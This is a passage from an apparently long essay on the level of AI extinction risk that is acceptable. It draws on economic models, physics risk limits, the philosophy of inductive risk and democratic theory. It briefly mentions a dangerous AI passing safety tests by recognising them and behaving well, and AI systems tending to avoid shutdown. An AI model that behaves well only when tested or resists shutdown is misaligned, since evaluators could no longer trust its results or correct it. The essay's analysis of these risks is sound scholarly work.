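The first model assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* for non-economists, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which reduces the benefit of using AI. In the case where this matters most, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case it no longer makes sense to use AI at all.

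Houlden also considers a six-month pause that would make AI 5% or 10% less dangerous per year of use. The pause is worthwhile only when gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the 10% reduction. Otherwise, the loss from delaying AI's benefits outweighs the gain in safety. In 2025, Houlden reported an error in a further calculation, of the best pause length. With the code corrected, pauses are worthwhile in some cases where the original calculation had shown none.

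A risk below the cutoff is still worth reducing if someone can do so cheaply. In the 2025 slides, Jones values a life at $10 million and calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US income per person. If that risk were spread over two decades, it would be worth spending about 5% of national income a year to remove it, even for people who placed no value on future generations. The same person could therefore accept a 2% risk if the only alternative were giving up AI, but find it outrageous if a modest expense would have removed it.

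### Bostrom's case for accepting very high risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated how much risk people should take for superintelligence, and his cutoffs are among the highest in the literature. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will probably die within months without it. He argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, because ageing and disease will kill nearly all of them within decades.

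His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect around 1,400 more years. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

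which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the comparison would be between 60 years and 40, and the cutoff would be 33%. Making those 60 years twice as good as life today would raise it to 67%.

Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that all years count equally. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the distant centuries lose most of their value and the 97% cutoff drops to about 44%. He also considers that each extra year may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot, although the average number of years is the same. But the effect is mild in the estimate he takes from health economics. Applied directly to 40 and 1,400 years, it would lower the cutoff only from 97% to about 93%.

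A more serious challenge comes from the view that a life is complete at around 70 and gains little from further years. The average person in Bostrom's model is about 30 and already expects to reach 70, so on this view the extra 1,360 years would count for almost nothing. The only other benefits would be a better life and protection against dying young. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. But someone could accept all the medical evidence about rejuvenation therapies and still hold this view.

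Adding the option to wait changes the acceptable risk the most. Suppose safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10% of its current level each year. It then makes sense to delay the launch until the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, waiting another year would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of the people who would have benefited from a successful launch would die during that year. If the risk started at 50%, the best launch date would be a little over nine years away. With 3% discounting, the launch should wait until the risk has fallen to 15%.

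The level of risk at which people should launch depends heavily on the speed of safety research. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that they should launch at any risk below about 69%. If it fell by half every year, they should wait until it reached about 3%. None of these changes involves anybody's values. In his more detailed models, Bostrom favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, so that researchers could study the real system during the pause.

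Old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people, so giving extra weight to the worst-off usually shortens the best delay. These conclusions assume a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work. He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, and that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

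### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to leaving out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also argues that the calculation measures people's well-being but ignores most of their preferences. Existing people may want humanity to continue after they die, and may care about descendants they will never meet. An analysis that considers only existing people can still count these wishes, so excluding them is a further choice beyond adopting the person-affecting view.

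Häggström expects that the average person would dismiss as absurd the offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. One reader replied that they would certainly accept 1% and seriously consider 20%. Häggström admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, but answered that people should at least be asked. That objection is about consent, so no cutoff for acceptable risk can settle it.

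Other readers criticised the paper on similar grounds. One tested how much the result depends on complete indifference to the future by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people who want only to live as long as possible should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. If they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait almost 20 years, until the risk was about 6%.

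Bostrom remarks that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of people who die. Another reader noticed that, on this reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is as good as a launch that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. Most people would call the second option mass murder. Someone who accepts the first option but rejects the second must think that how the danger is distributed matters, which is not captured by average life expectancy.

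Several objections concerned facts rather than values. Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, a surviving elite might keep the benefits for itself, and a failed launch might leave people in a condition worse than death. Bostrom briefly discusses the first possibility. If people knew that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI, and fewer people would die during the wait than die in ten years at today's rate. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

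In reply to his critics, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that its implications were worth working out. That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics. It also means that the 97% figure isn't his own judgment of how much risk the world should take, and anyone who quotes it as a recommendation is adding their own value judgment.

### Three in a million, or far less

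Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, would let it proceed only if the chance of this was below three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, a three-in-a-million chance equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

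The evidence for this limit is one magazine interview, published 14 years after the test. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, denied that there had ever been such a probability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his published reply to a professor who had repeated Buck's figure.

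The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), found that the project's scientific report on the danger contained no probability and no basis for calculating one. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably invented the figure. But Kent found no sign that Compton ever corrected Buck's account, and thinks Compton probably did say it. The story is therefore fair evidence of roughly how much danger Compton was prepared to accept, though it is worthless as an estimate of the danger itself.

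Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Compton was comparing two options, as Fischhoff recommends, and thought extinction so much worse that even preventing a Nazi victory justified only a tiny risk. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so the strongest reason for taking the risk was gone.

Kent's main subject was the particle collider at Brookhaven, whose safety Busza and colleagues had also studied. A second group of physicists calculated that the chance of destroying the Earth over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound safe. For one person, that is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But for six billion people, the same bound means up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would have approved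 a collider certain to kill 120 people.

Alvaro de Rujula, who led the group that had calculated the bound, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent defended it by arguing that people normally dislike large losses at least in proportion to their size. If so, a tiny chance of killing six billion people must be at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. He also distinguished a bound from an estimate. The physicists had shown that the risk was no higher than a certain level, and the true risk could have been zero. But he argued that when a bound is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound.

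Kent then borrowed a standard from British radiation policy, which aimed to keep the annual chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Extinction would kill about a billion times as many, so a consistent limit would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Next he counted future generations. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for the next billion years, each living a century, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number alive at once, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

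These limits can't transfer directly to AI. Kent concedes that they take little account of benefits, and superintelligence might cure diseases, which nobody expected from the collider. They would also be hard to apply consistently, because the annual chance that a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth is about 10⁻⁸, ten million times the looser of his two limits. Still, his reasoning shows that a cutoff of even 1% is far looser than ordinary safety standards.

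Economic models can also imply that only a very low risk is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner (2025) compared scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance and found that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in AI safety. According to the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, the acceptable risk of extinction in their model is below 1 in 100,000 if people are as risk-averse as research suggests.

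### Which disagreements are about values

Bostrom's and Kent's numbers look as if they describe different worlds, but a change of values alone can lead from one to the other. Under Bostrom's assumptions, each living person gains 1,360 years if superintelligence succeeds and loses 40 if it kills everyone. Suppose someone thinks that extinction is k times as bad as those lost years taken separately. That person will accept a risk of up to

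1,360 ÷ (1,360 + 40k)

If k is 1, the cutoff is Bostrom's 97%. Someone might set k at 100 because losing everyone at once would also end every family, language and unfinished project, and the cutoff would then be 25%. Using Kent's count of future lives would put k at ten million and the cutoff at about three in a million, which is almost exactly the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, though the match is a coincidence. All three cutoffs are based on the same facts about the technology and differ only because of the value chosen for k.

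The last calculation counts future people only as potential victims. If superintelligence would give them 1,400-year lives that they could not get otherwise, they would have as much to gain as people today, and the cutoff would rise back towards 97%. If a later generation could build superintelligence more safely, refusing now would only delay those benefits. Someone who cares deeply about future generations therefore also needs to know whether the opportunity will come again, which is a question of fact.

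Several other assumptions that move the cutoff also mix factual questions with value judgments. Experts are the right people to ask how long people would live after a successful launch, how quickly safety research would reduce the risk, and whether medicine could make progress without superintelligence, even if they can't yet answer these questions. But it takes a value judgment, not expertise, to decide how much a 900th year of life is worth, how much extra weight to give the poor, and whether the end of humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths.

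Gamma is harder to classify. Economists estimate it from how people save, insure themselves and choose between jobs, so it looks like a measurement. The same is true of the value of a year of life, which Jones takes from studies of much smaller risks. But using these figures to decide what danger everyone should face is a form of bootstrapping, and it has the same weakness as Starr's use of accident statistics. A worker's choice between two jobs doesn't show whether that worker would risk human extinction for a larger income. Lowering gamma from 2 to 1 in Jones's second model raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 35%, and a reader who sees only the result may mistake it for a finding about AI.

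## Whether risk estimates can be kept free of value judgments

Jones and Bostrom calculate how large a chance of catastrophe people should accept, but leave others to estimate the actual chance. Dividing the work this way makes sense if experts can produce the estimate without making value judgments. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether they can.

### How sure a scientist should be

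No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much more evidence to declare that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to declare that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The evidence doesn't show how much worse a death is than a broken buckle, so the scientist has to make that judgment. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

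Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they risked an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question. Buck's interview with Compton, which gave a limit of three in a million, appeared six years later.

Some arithmetic shows how the costs of error determine the evidence needed. Suppose a scientist must call a system either safe or unsafe. Let p be the probability that it would cause the harm, L the loss if the scientist wrongly calls it safe, and B the benefit that people miss if the scientist wrongly calls it unsafe. Correct answers cost nothing. The expected cost of saying "safe" is p × L, and the expected cost of saying "unsafe" is (1 − p) × B. "Safe" is the better answer only if p × L is less than (1 − p) × B, which means

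p < B ÷ (B + L)

Now suppose the system starts with a 50% chance of being dangerous. Safe systems always pass a certain test, and dangerous ones pass it half the time, so each pass halves the odds of danger.

| Loss from a wrong "safe" (L), compared with a wrong "unsafe" (B) | "Safe" requires a probability of harm below | Passes needed in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times as bad | 9.1% | 4 |
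| 100 times as bad | 1% | 7 |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% | 10 |
| A million times as bad | 1 in a million | 20 |

Two scientists who watch the same system pass seven tests can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to call it safe. The figures in the table hold only if the tests are independent. A dangerous AI system that recognised tests and behaved well in them would pass all 20, and the scientists would learn nothing from its results.

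The formula is another form of the extinction-risk cutoff. It gives Bostrom's 97% if B and L are the years of life gained and lost in his simplest model. So a scientist who announces that superintelligence is safe has already chosen a cutoff for everyone.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and let other people act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of live virus is 1 in 1,000. A vet vaccinating pet monkeys might think that wrongly using the batch is 100 times as bad as wrongly discarding it. The vet would accept any risk below about 1%, and so would accept the batch. A doctor vaccinating children might put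 the ratio at 100,000, and would have to reject it. A scientist who only declared the vaccine safe or unsafe would give one of them the wrong answer, but both could use the probability.

Hubinger and Irving did what Jeffrey recommends when they gave percentages for AI catastrophe. But Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving a probability for them. Rudner had also anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's argument among the weightiest objections to his view.

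Rudner's objection matters most when the probability is very uncertain. A casino can report the odds at roulette without considering what would happen if they were wrong, because any error will be tiny. Someone who says 10% but could as easily have said 1% or 40% may choose a number partly by thinking about which mistake would be worse.

The format of a report can also force scientists to make a value judgment. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* argues that Rudner's conclusion still holds for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. Suppose a government wants every risk classified as low, medium or high, and "high" starts at 10%. An adviser whose estimate runs from 8% to 12% has to choose between medium and high, and the evidence doesn't determine which is right.

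### Choices made during the research

Scientists make many smaller decisions that affect a probability before they report it. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) traces these decisions in research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined the animals' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

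The original researchers found tumours in 20 of the 50 female rats given the middle dose of dioxin. In 1980, a reviewer working for the Environmental Protection Agency looked at the same slides and found tumours in 27. In 1990, seven pathologists reviewed them again at the request of the paper industry and found nine. The seven often disagreed and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result of their review.

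Pathologists who count every doubtful growth as a tumour make dioxin look more dangerous and may burden industry with needless costs, while those who dismiss doubtful growths may expose the public to harm. Hiding which rats received which dose wouldn't solve the problem, because the higher doses visibly damage the liver and the pathologists can tell which rats received them.

Researchers face similar choices before and after they read the slides. They must decide how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as a real effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more dangers. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

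They must also choose a model for doses lower than any they tested. Under one model, dioxin is harmless below some threshold, and under another, the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The Dow study could not show which model is right, because 50 rats at each dose are too few to reveal a 1% rise in cancer. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

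Douglas thinks that scientists' values can affect how much evidence they demand and which way they lean in doubtful cases, but that wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe it is. She sees no need for value judgments where an error is very unlikely or would have no effect outside the laboratory. Her argument therefore applies to research that is both uncertain and consequential, which includes research on AI catastrophe.

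### Hedged reports

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, agrees that scientists have to make such choices if they must give a plain answer under uncertainty, but he thinks they can refuse to give one. In the dioxin case, they could report all the readings of the slides and the results of both models, and say what follows from each. A statement such as "if there is a safe threshold, the limit could be 100 times higher" doesn't commit them to either model. Betz wants this for democratic reasons, because if experts' values shape the findings governments rely on, a few unelected experts help to set society's goals.

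His main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest, scientists barely understand a process and should say so. At successively higher levels, they can report a direction of change, an order of magnitude, a range, a likelihood, and a full probability distribution. Authors are supposed to claim no more than their level of understanding supports.

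Betz quotes a later reply in which Douglas argues that scientists must still make a moral judgment about whether they have described their uncertainty accurately enough. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns. Some doubt remains even then, but nobody takes such doubt into account when making a decision.

Such statements exist, but they may be too weak to help. For example, it is certain that superintelligence might or might not kill everyone, but a government learns nothing from hearing this. An adviser who wants to be more precise must decide how much risk of error to accept. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and this seems to be one of them.

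*Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a middle position, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where the choice of method adds little uncertainty to the estimate and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the result. Climate science does not meet these conditions. AI forecasting probably does worse, since different methods give very different answers and the results are easy to misread, as happened with Aaronson's 2%.

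### Choosing what to measure

Even when everyone agrees on the data, someone has to choose how to measure the risk. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, borrow an example from American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, but deaths per miner rose slightly. For instance, if the workforce halved while output stayed constant, and deaths fell from 100 to 55 a year, deaths per ton would fall by 45% but deaths per miner would rise by 10%. A government that needs a certain amount of coal might prefer to measure deaths per ton, while a union leader would probably prefer deaths per miner.

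A scientist who follows Jeffrey and reports only a probability can still influence the decision by how they phrase it. Kunreuther and Slovic describe an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients survived each treatment, and others read how many died. The figures were equivalent, but 18% chose radiation with one wording and 44% with the other. The wording affected doctors as much as everyone else.

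*The Role of Risk Assessment in Facility Siting* (Lathrop 1980) describes much larger differences in the dispute over a liquefied natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California. Consultants to the gas company and staff of the federal regulator both found the risk extremely low or negligible, and both said their assumptions were cautious, though many of their figures differed. The city hired another firm, which combined assumptions and model results from those two studies with others from the Coast Guard. The firm estimated 5.7 deaths a year, about 380 times the gas company's figure.

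The city's consultants also described several worst cases without saying how likely they were. In one, a cloud of flammable vapour covered as many as 70,000 people. These descriptions had more political effect than the estimate of 5.7 deaths, and opposition to the terminal grew. In September 1977, California's legislature passed a law that ruled out Oxnard as a site, though Lathrop thinks it might have done so even without the worst cases. Three months later, the federal agency approved the site as acceptably safe.

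Betz counts statements about what is possible among the useful things scientists can report. Such statements were influential at Oxnard, but leaving out the probabilities did not make them neutral. As Lathrop points out, how terrible a worst case looks depends on the imagination and motives of the analyst who describes it. The estimates that legislators used to decide how remote a terminal should be were not much firmer. Estimates of the farthest a flammable cloud could travel ranged from 1 to 50 miles, depending on the assumptions.

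### What an estimate of AI catastrophe includes

Anyone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe first has to define catastrophe. Extinction is the clearest case, but many estimates concern "existential catastrophe", which also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Suppose AI systems held all political power and gave everyone a long, comfortable life. Some people would call that a catastrophe and others a success. The two groups could agree on the probability of this outcome and still give very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

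The size of a risk estimate also depends on the period it covers. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade, 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers ten years, while the 30% that Gowers mentions covers five. If the annual risk stayed constant, that 30% would become 51% over ten years. A short period makes the danger look smaller and leaves out people who will be alive later, so choosing one can amount to a judgment about whose deaths count.

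Estimates also depend on what governments and companies do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if companies race to build superintelligence and 2% if governments slow them down, and a forecaster thinks a race is 70% likely. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 14.6%. That figure is of little use to a public deciding whether to allow the race, because it includes a guess about what the public will decide. People would need to see the 20% and the 2% separately, as Betz's conditional statements would allow.

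*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites expert estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe ranging from effectively zero (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). If "effectively zero" means 1 in 10,000, a simple average of the two estimates is about 50%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds, another standard method, gives 9%. If it means 1 in a million, the simple average hardly changes, but the second method gives 1%.

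The simple average lets one very worried expert keep the combined estimate high, while the geometric mean lets one very confident optimist pull it down. For ordinary forecasts, such as tomorrow's weather, analysts can check which method has worked better in the past. There is no record of AI catastrophes to check against, so the choice may depend on Rudner's question of whether a false alarm would be worse than false reassurance.

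Someone also has to decide who counts as an expert. Field surveyed 111 people who work on AI and asked them to rate the claim that people generally overstate its catastrophic risks, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey is weak evidence about each group, since only about one in ten of those invited replied and most of the few safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. But with differences this large, whoever chooses the panel can largely determine its average.

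Field also found that the least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Learning about these ideas may make people more worried, which could be a reason to give more weight to safety researchers. Or people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its dangers. Which explanation is right is a question of fact, so some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same values.

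### Questions beyond the reach of experiment

In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the word "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. One of his examples was the effect of very low doses of radiation. He calculated that testing directly whether a small dose raised the mutation rate in mice by half a percent would require about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of an extremely unlikely reactor accident, because nobody could run enough reactors for long enough to measure it. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where science ended and trans-science began.

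The chance that superintelligence would kill everyone is trans-scientific in this sense, because nobody can measure it by running repeated trials. Researchers can test some related questions, such as whether a particular AI system deceives its users, and the results should affect their estimates. But somebody still has to judge how far results from today's systems apply to much more capable ones.

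A trans-scientific question is still a question of fact. Low doses of radiation either cause mutations or don't, and a vote cannot change that. But in such cases experts lack a record of successful predictions, which is normally the best reason to trust them. Their judgment may still be better than other people's, but this is harder to show.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1990) went further in *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, criticising the "Expert-Judgment Strategy", the assumption that experts know the actual risk of a technology while the public knows only a perceived risk. She argued that all risks are perceived. Experts' estimates of the same risk often differ by a factor of between 100 and a million. When they have only statistics to go on, experts make the same errors about probability as laypeople. They also tend to become more confident as they gather information,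 whether or not it makes them more accurate.

One of Shrader-Frechette's examples is formaldehyde, a chemical used in pressed wood. In 1987, the Environmental Protection Agency said that people exposed to treated wood could face a cancer risk of 2 in 10,000 over ten years. Experts at Harvard called the assessment premature and the true risk uncertain, while scientists at the American Cancer Society and elsewhere thought the agency had underestimated the risk. Shrader-Frechette also objected that experts usually define risk as the probability of death, while laypeople also consider whether they consented to it and whether it threatens their civil liberties. A layperson who calls a technology high-risk may therefore be right about the probability of death.

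Her claim that there are no risks except perceived ones is harder to defend. Asbestos was killing people before anybody knew it was dangerous. She accepts that some perceptions are better than others, because people can check them against accident records and later events. That leaves plenty of room for expertise, but experts have to earn their authority through accurate predictions rather than claim it from their profession.

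Shrader-Frechette recommends negotiation when research can't settle a dispute. In 1964, a conflict began over a power project that could harm striped bass in the Hudson River. After more than a decade of work and tens of millions of dollars, biologists still could not say what the long-term effects on the fish would be. The Environmental Protection Agency and five power companies then agreed on measures to limit the harm, including credit for shutting down generators at certain times, without first agreeing on how large the harm was. The agreement was possible partly because the companies could adjust their operations week by week. Such adjustments would not be possible after the launch of a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

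### Bringing the public into the estimate

Thirteen years after the Red Book distinguished risk assessment from risk management, the National Research Council published *Understanding Risk*, which recommended that analysts and the people affected by a decision exchange views throughout the process. One of its chapters, *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, calls for both analysis and deliberation from the beginning. Analysis means using systematic methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation means discussing which questions to ask and what to make of the answers.

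The chapter describes a dispute in Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely poor and African American city that already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several toxic waste sites. When a company wanted to build a plant there to clean contaminated soil, the state proposed to estimate how much the plant would add to residents' health risks. Community representatives objected that the city already bore more than its share of pollution. The regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to study the combined risk from all the pollution in Chester. The residents had changed the question the scientists would answer without disputing the state's arithmetic.

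Estimates of AI risk raise the same issue. If each developer calculates only the risk its next system adds to the danger its rivals have already created, each may find that the addition is small. People who might die in the catastrophe have more reason to ask about the total risk.

There is a good case that all this defeats the division of labour. An estimate of AI risk depends on dozens of choices, many of which look purely technical. If analysts knew that the public would accept a risk of up to 1%, they could choose assumptions that gave 0.9%, perhaps without realising it. Involving the public in those choices might make matters worse. Voters who wanted the benefits of AI could insist on optimistic assumptions, and experts would lose the independence they need to tell people they are wrong.

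The same facts can also support the opposing view, that the public is entitled to a larger role than Davis gave it in 1976. If expertise gives nobody authority over values, it gives nobody authority over the values inside an estimate. Kunreuther and Slovic want more public participation in both risk assessment and the final decision. Citizens could leave technical work such as examining rat livers to experts and decide what counts as a catastrophe, which period and policies to compare, and how much worse it would be to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. Analysts would follow these instructions but would still have to report results that the citizens disliked. Under Douglas's rule, neither group could treat its hopes as evidence.

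The second case is more convincing when analysts can show how the estimate changes with each choice. They can then bring to the public only the choices that affect the decision. If citizens would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and every reasonable set of assumptions gives more than 1%, the values hidden in the estimate don't affect the decision. If citizens would accept up to 20%, the method of averaging could determine the decision. Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates combine to 50% by one method and 9% by the other, so analysts who picked the method on their own would also have decided whether to go ahead.

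## Why knowing the odds may not confer the right to decide

Suppose analysts and citizens had worked through all those choices together, and everybody agreed that superintelligence carried a 2% chance of extinction. According to step 3 of the argument, the analysts would still have no more right than anyone else to decide whether that chance is worth taking. Some critics reject this because they think the public is too confused about danger to decide well. Others reject it because they think some people understand right and wrong better than the rest of us.

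### Dahl's case against guardians

Nuclear strategy is the closest precedent for leaving a decision about catastrophe to specialists. The political scientist Robert Dahl examined it in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and in a lecture adapted from it, published in Spanish as *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985). He called the alternative to democracy "guardianship". Guardians would know what is good for the public and how to achieve it, and would put it ahead of their own interests, but the public could not vote them out. The idea goes back to Plato, and Dahl thought nuclear weapons were about the strongest possible case for it, because few policies are so technical and none could kill so many people.

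He replied that nuclear policy depends on moral questions as well as technical ones, such as whether a country may risk nuclear war to deter an enemy, which targets it may attack, and when it would do better to surrender. American Catholic bishops had raised such questions in a pastoral letter in 1983, and according to Dahl even their harshest critics agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons require moral judgment. Choosing deterrence means deciding what risk is acceptable. Some opponents of deterrence thought nuclear war so terrible that nothing could justify any chance of it. Its defenders answered that disarming unilaterally would also risk war, and would probably end in Soviet domination.

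Dahl compares two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came anyway, it would kill almost every American. Under the second, war is more likely but would kill about a quarter of them. If, to use invented figures, the chance of war were 1% under the first strategy and 4% under the second, each would have an expected death toll of about 2.4 million in a population of 240 million. Military experts could supply all these figures, but their expertise would not settle which strategy is better. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made American nuclear policy were unusually good at moral judgment, and he suspected that their training might have weakened it.

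He also criticised their technical record. After the United States began putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same, as critics had predicted, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. These failures are alarming, but they concern matters of fact, so they don't support step 3. A government whose planners predict Soviet behaviour badly could look for better planners.

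Two other parts of Dahl's case apply less well to AI. He argued that people who govern themselves learn from their mistakes, but no one would be left to learn from a mistake that caused human extinction. He also distinguished the permanent rule he opposed from authority that the public delegates and can take back. A parliament that asked an agency to set a limit on AI risk would not be appointing guardians as long as it could overrule or abolish the agency.

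Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's claim that ordinary people are as competent in moral matters as any elite. Shaveko argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. If that is right, step 3 needs an argument that works even when some people judge better than others.

### Why being right is not enough

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones, but he denies that those people may therefore rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy", and he replies to anyone who makes it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented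 to their government, so its authority must rest on something else.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument that Estlund attacks. According to that argument, political questions have true answers, only a few people know them, and those who know them should rule, so the few should rule. Philosophers call this epistocracy, which Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* defines as a regime in which those who know best rule. Many democrats reply that political questions have no true answers, or that everyone knows the answers equally well. Estlund rejects only the premise that those who know should rule. His approach suits disputes about AI because its supporters don't have to claim that all opinions about human extinction are equally good.

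Estlund explains the point with religion. If one church really knew God's will, and knowledge gave authority, members of every other faith would have to obey its leaders, even though they had no idea that the leaders were right. He thinks that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, but many mistaken ones do. He leaves the exact boundary open.

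Suppose Kent's limit on extinction risk, one in 10²² a year, is right. A panel of physicists that imposed this limit would have to justify it to patients who might die waiting for AI to find a cure, and who think people alive today matter more than people a billion years from now. Those patients may be wrong, but they are neither crazy nor vicious. A panel that followed Bostrom's model and launched superintelligence at a 19% risk would have the same difficulty justifying its decision to Häggström.

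*Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund's contribution to a Cato Unbound exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, gives a further reason to doubt that experts should rule. Highly educated people may share other traits that narrow their moral vision. Caplan's research had corrected for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund thinks there could be other such factors that nobody has yet learned to look for. He doesn't claim that these factors exist, but thinks it is enough that a reasonable citizen could suspect they do. A citizen who suspected AI specialists of such a bias would probably look first at their salaries and their shares in AI companies.

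Estlund does care whether decisions are good. If fairness were all that mattered, he says, a country could replace elections with coin flips, which treat everyone equally because nobody can influence the result. People would not accept this, apparently because they expect voters to do better than a coin. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, but only because trials tend to reach the right verdict. So if the public's decisions about AI were no better than chance, Estlund's theory would give people little reason to respect them.

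### Citizens choose aims, experts choose means

Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, has proposed a way to use experts without letting them rule. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), and later in *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), he has citizens choose society's aims, including how to trade one aim against another. Politicians, officials and experts then work out the means. Citizens don't need to understand the technical work, just as a taxi passenger can name a destination without knowing the route. They do need some assurance that the experts are pursuing the aims citizens chose. For this, Christiano relies partly on experts with different outlooks to check one another, and on people in parties, interest groups and the press who understand enough of the subject to follow the experts and report back.

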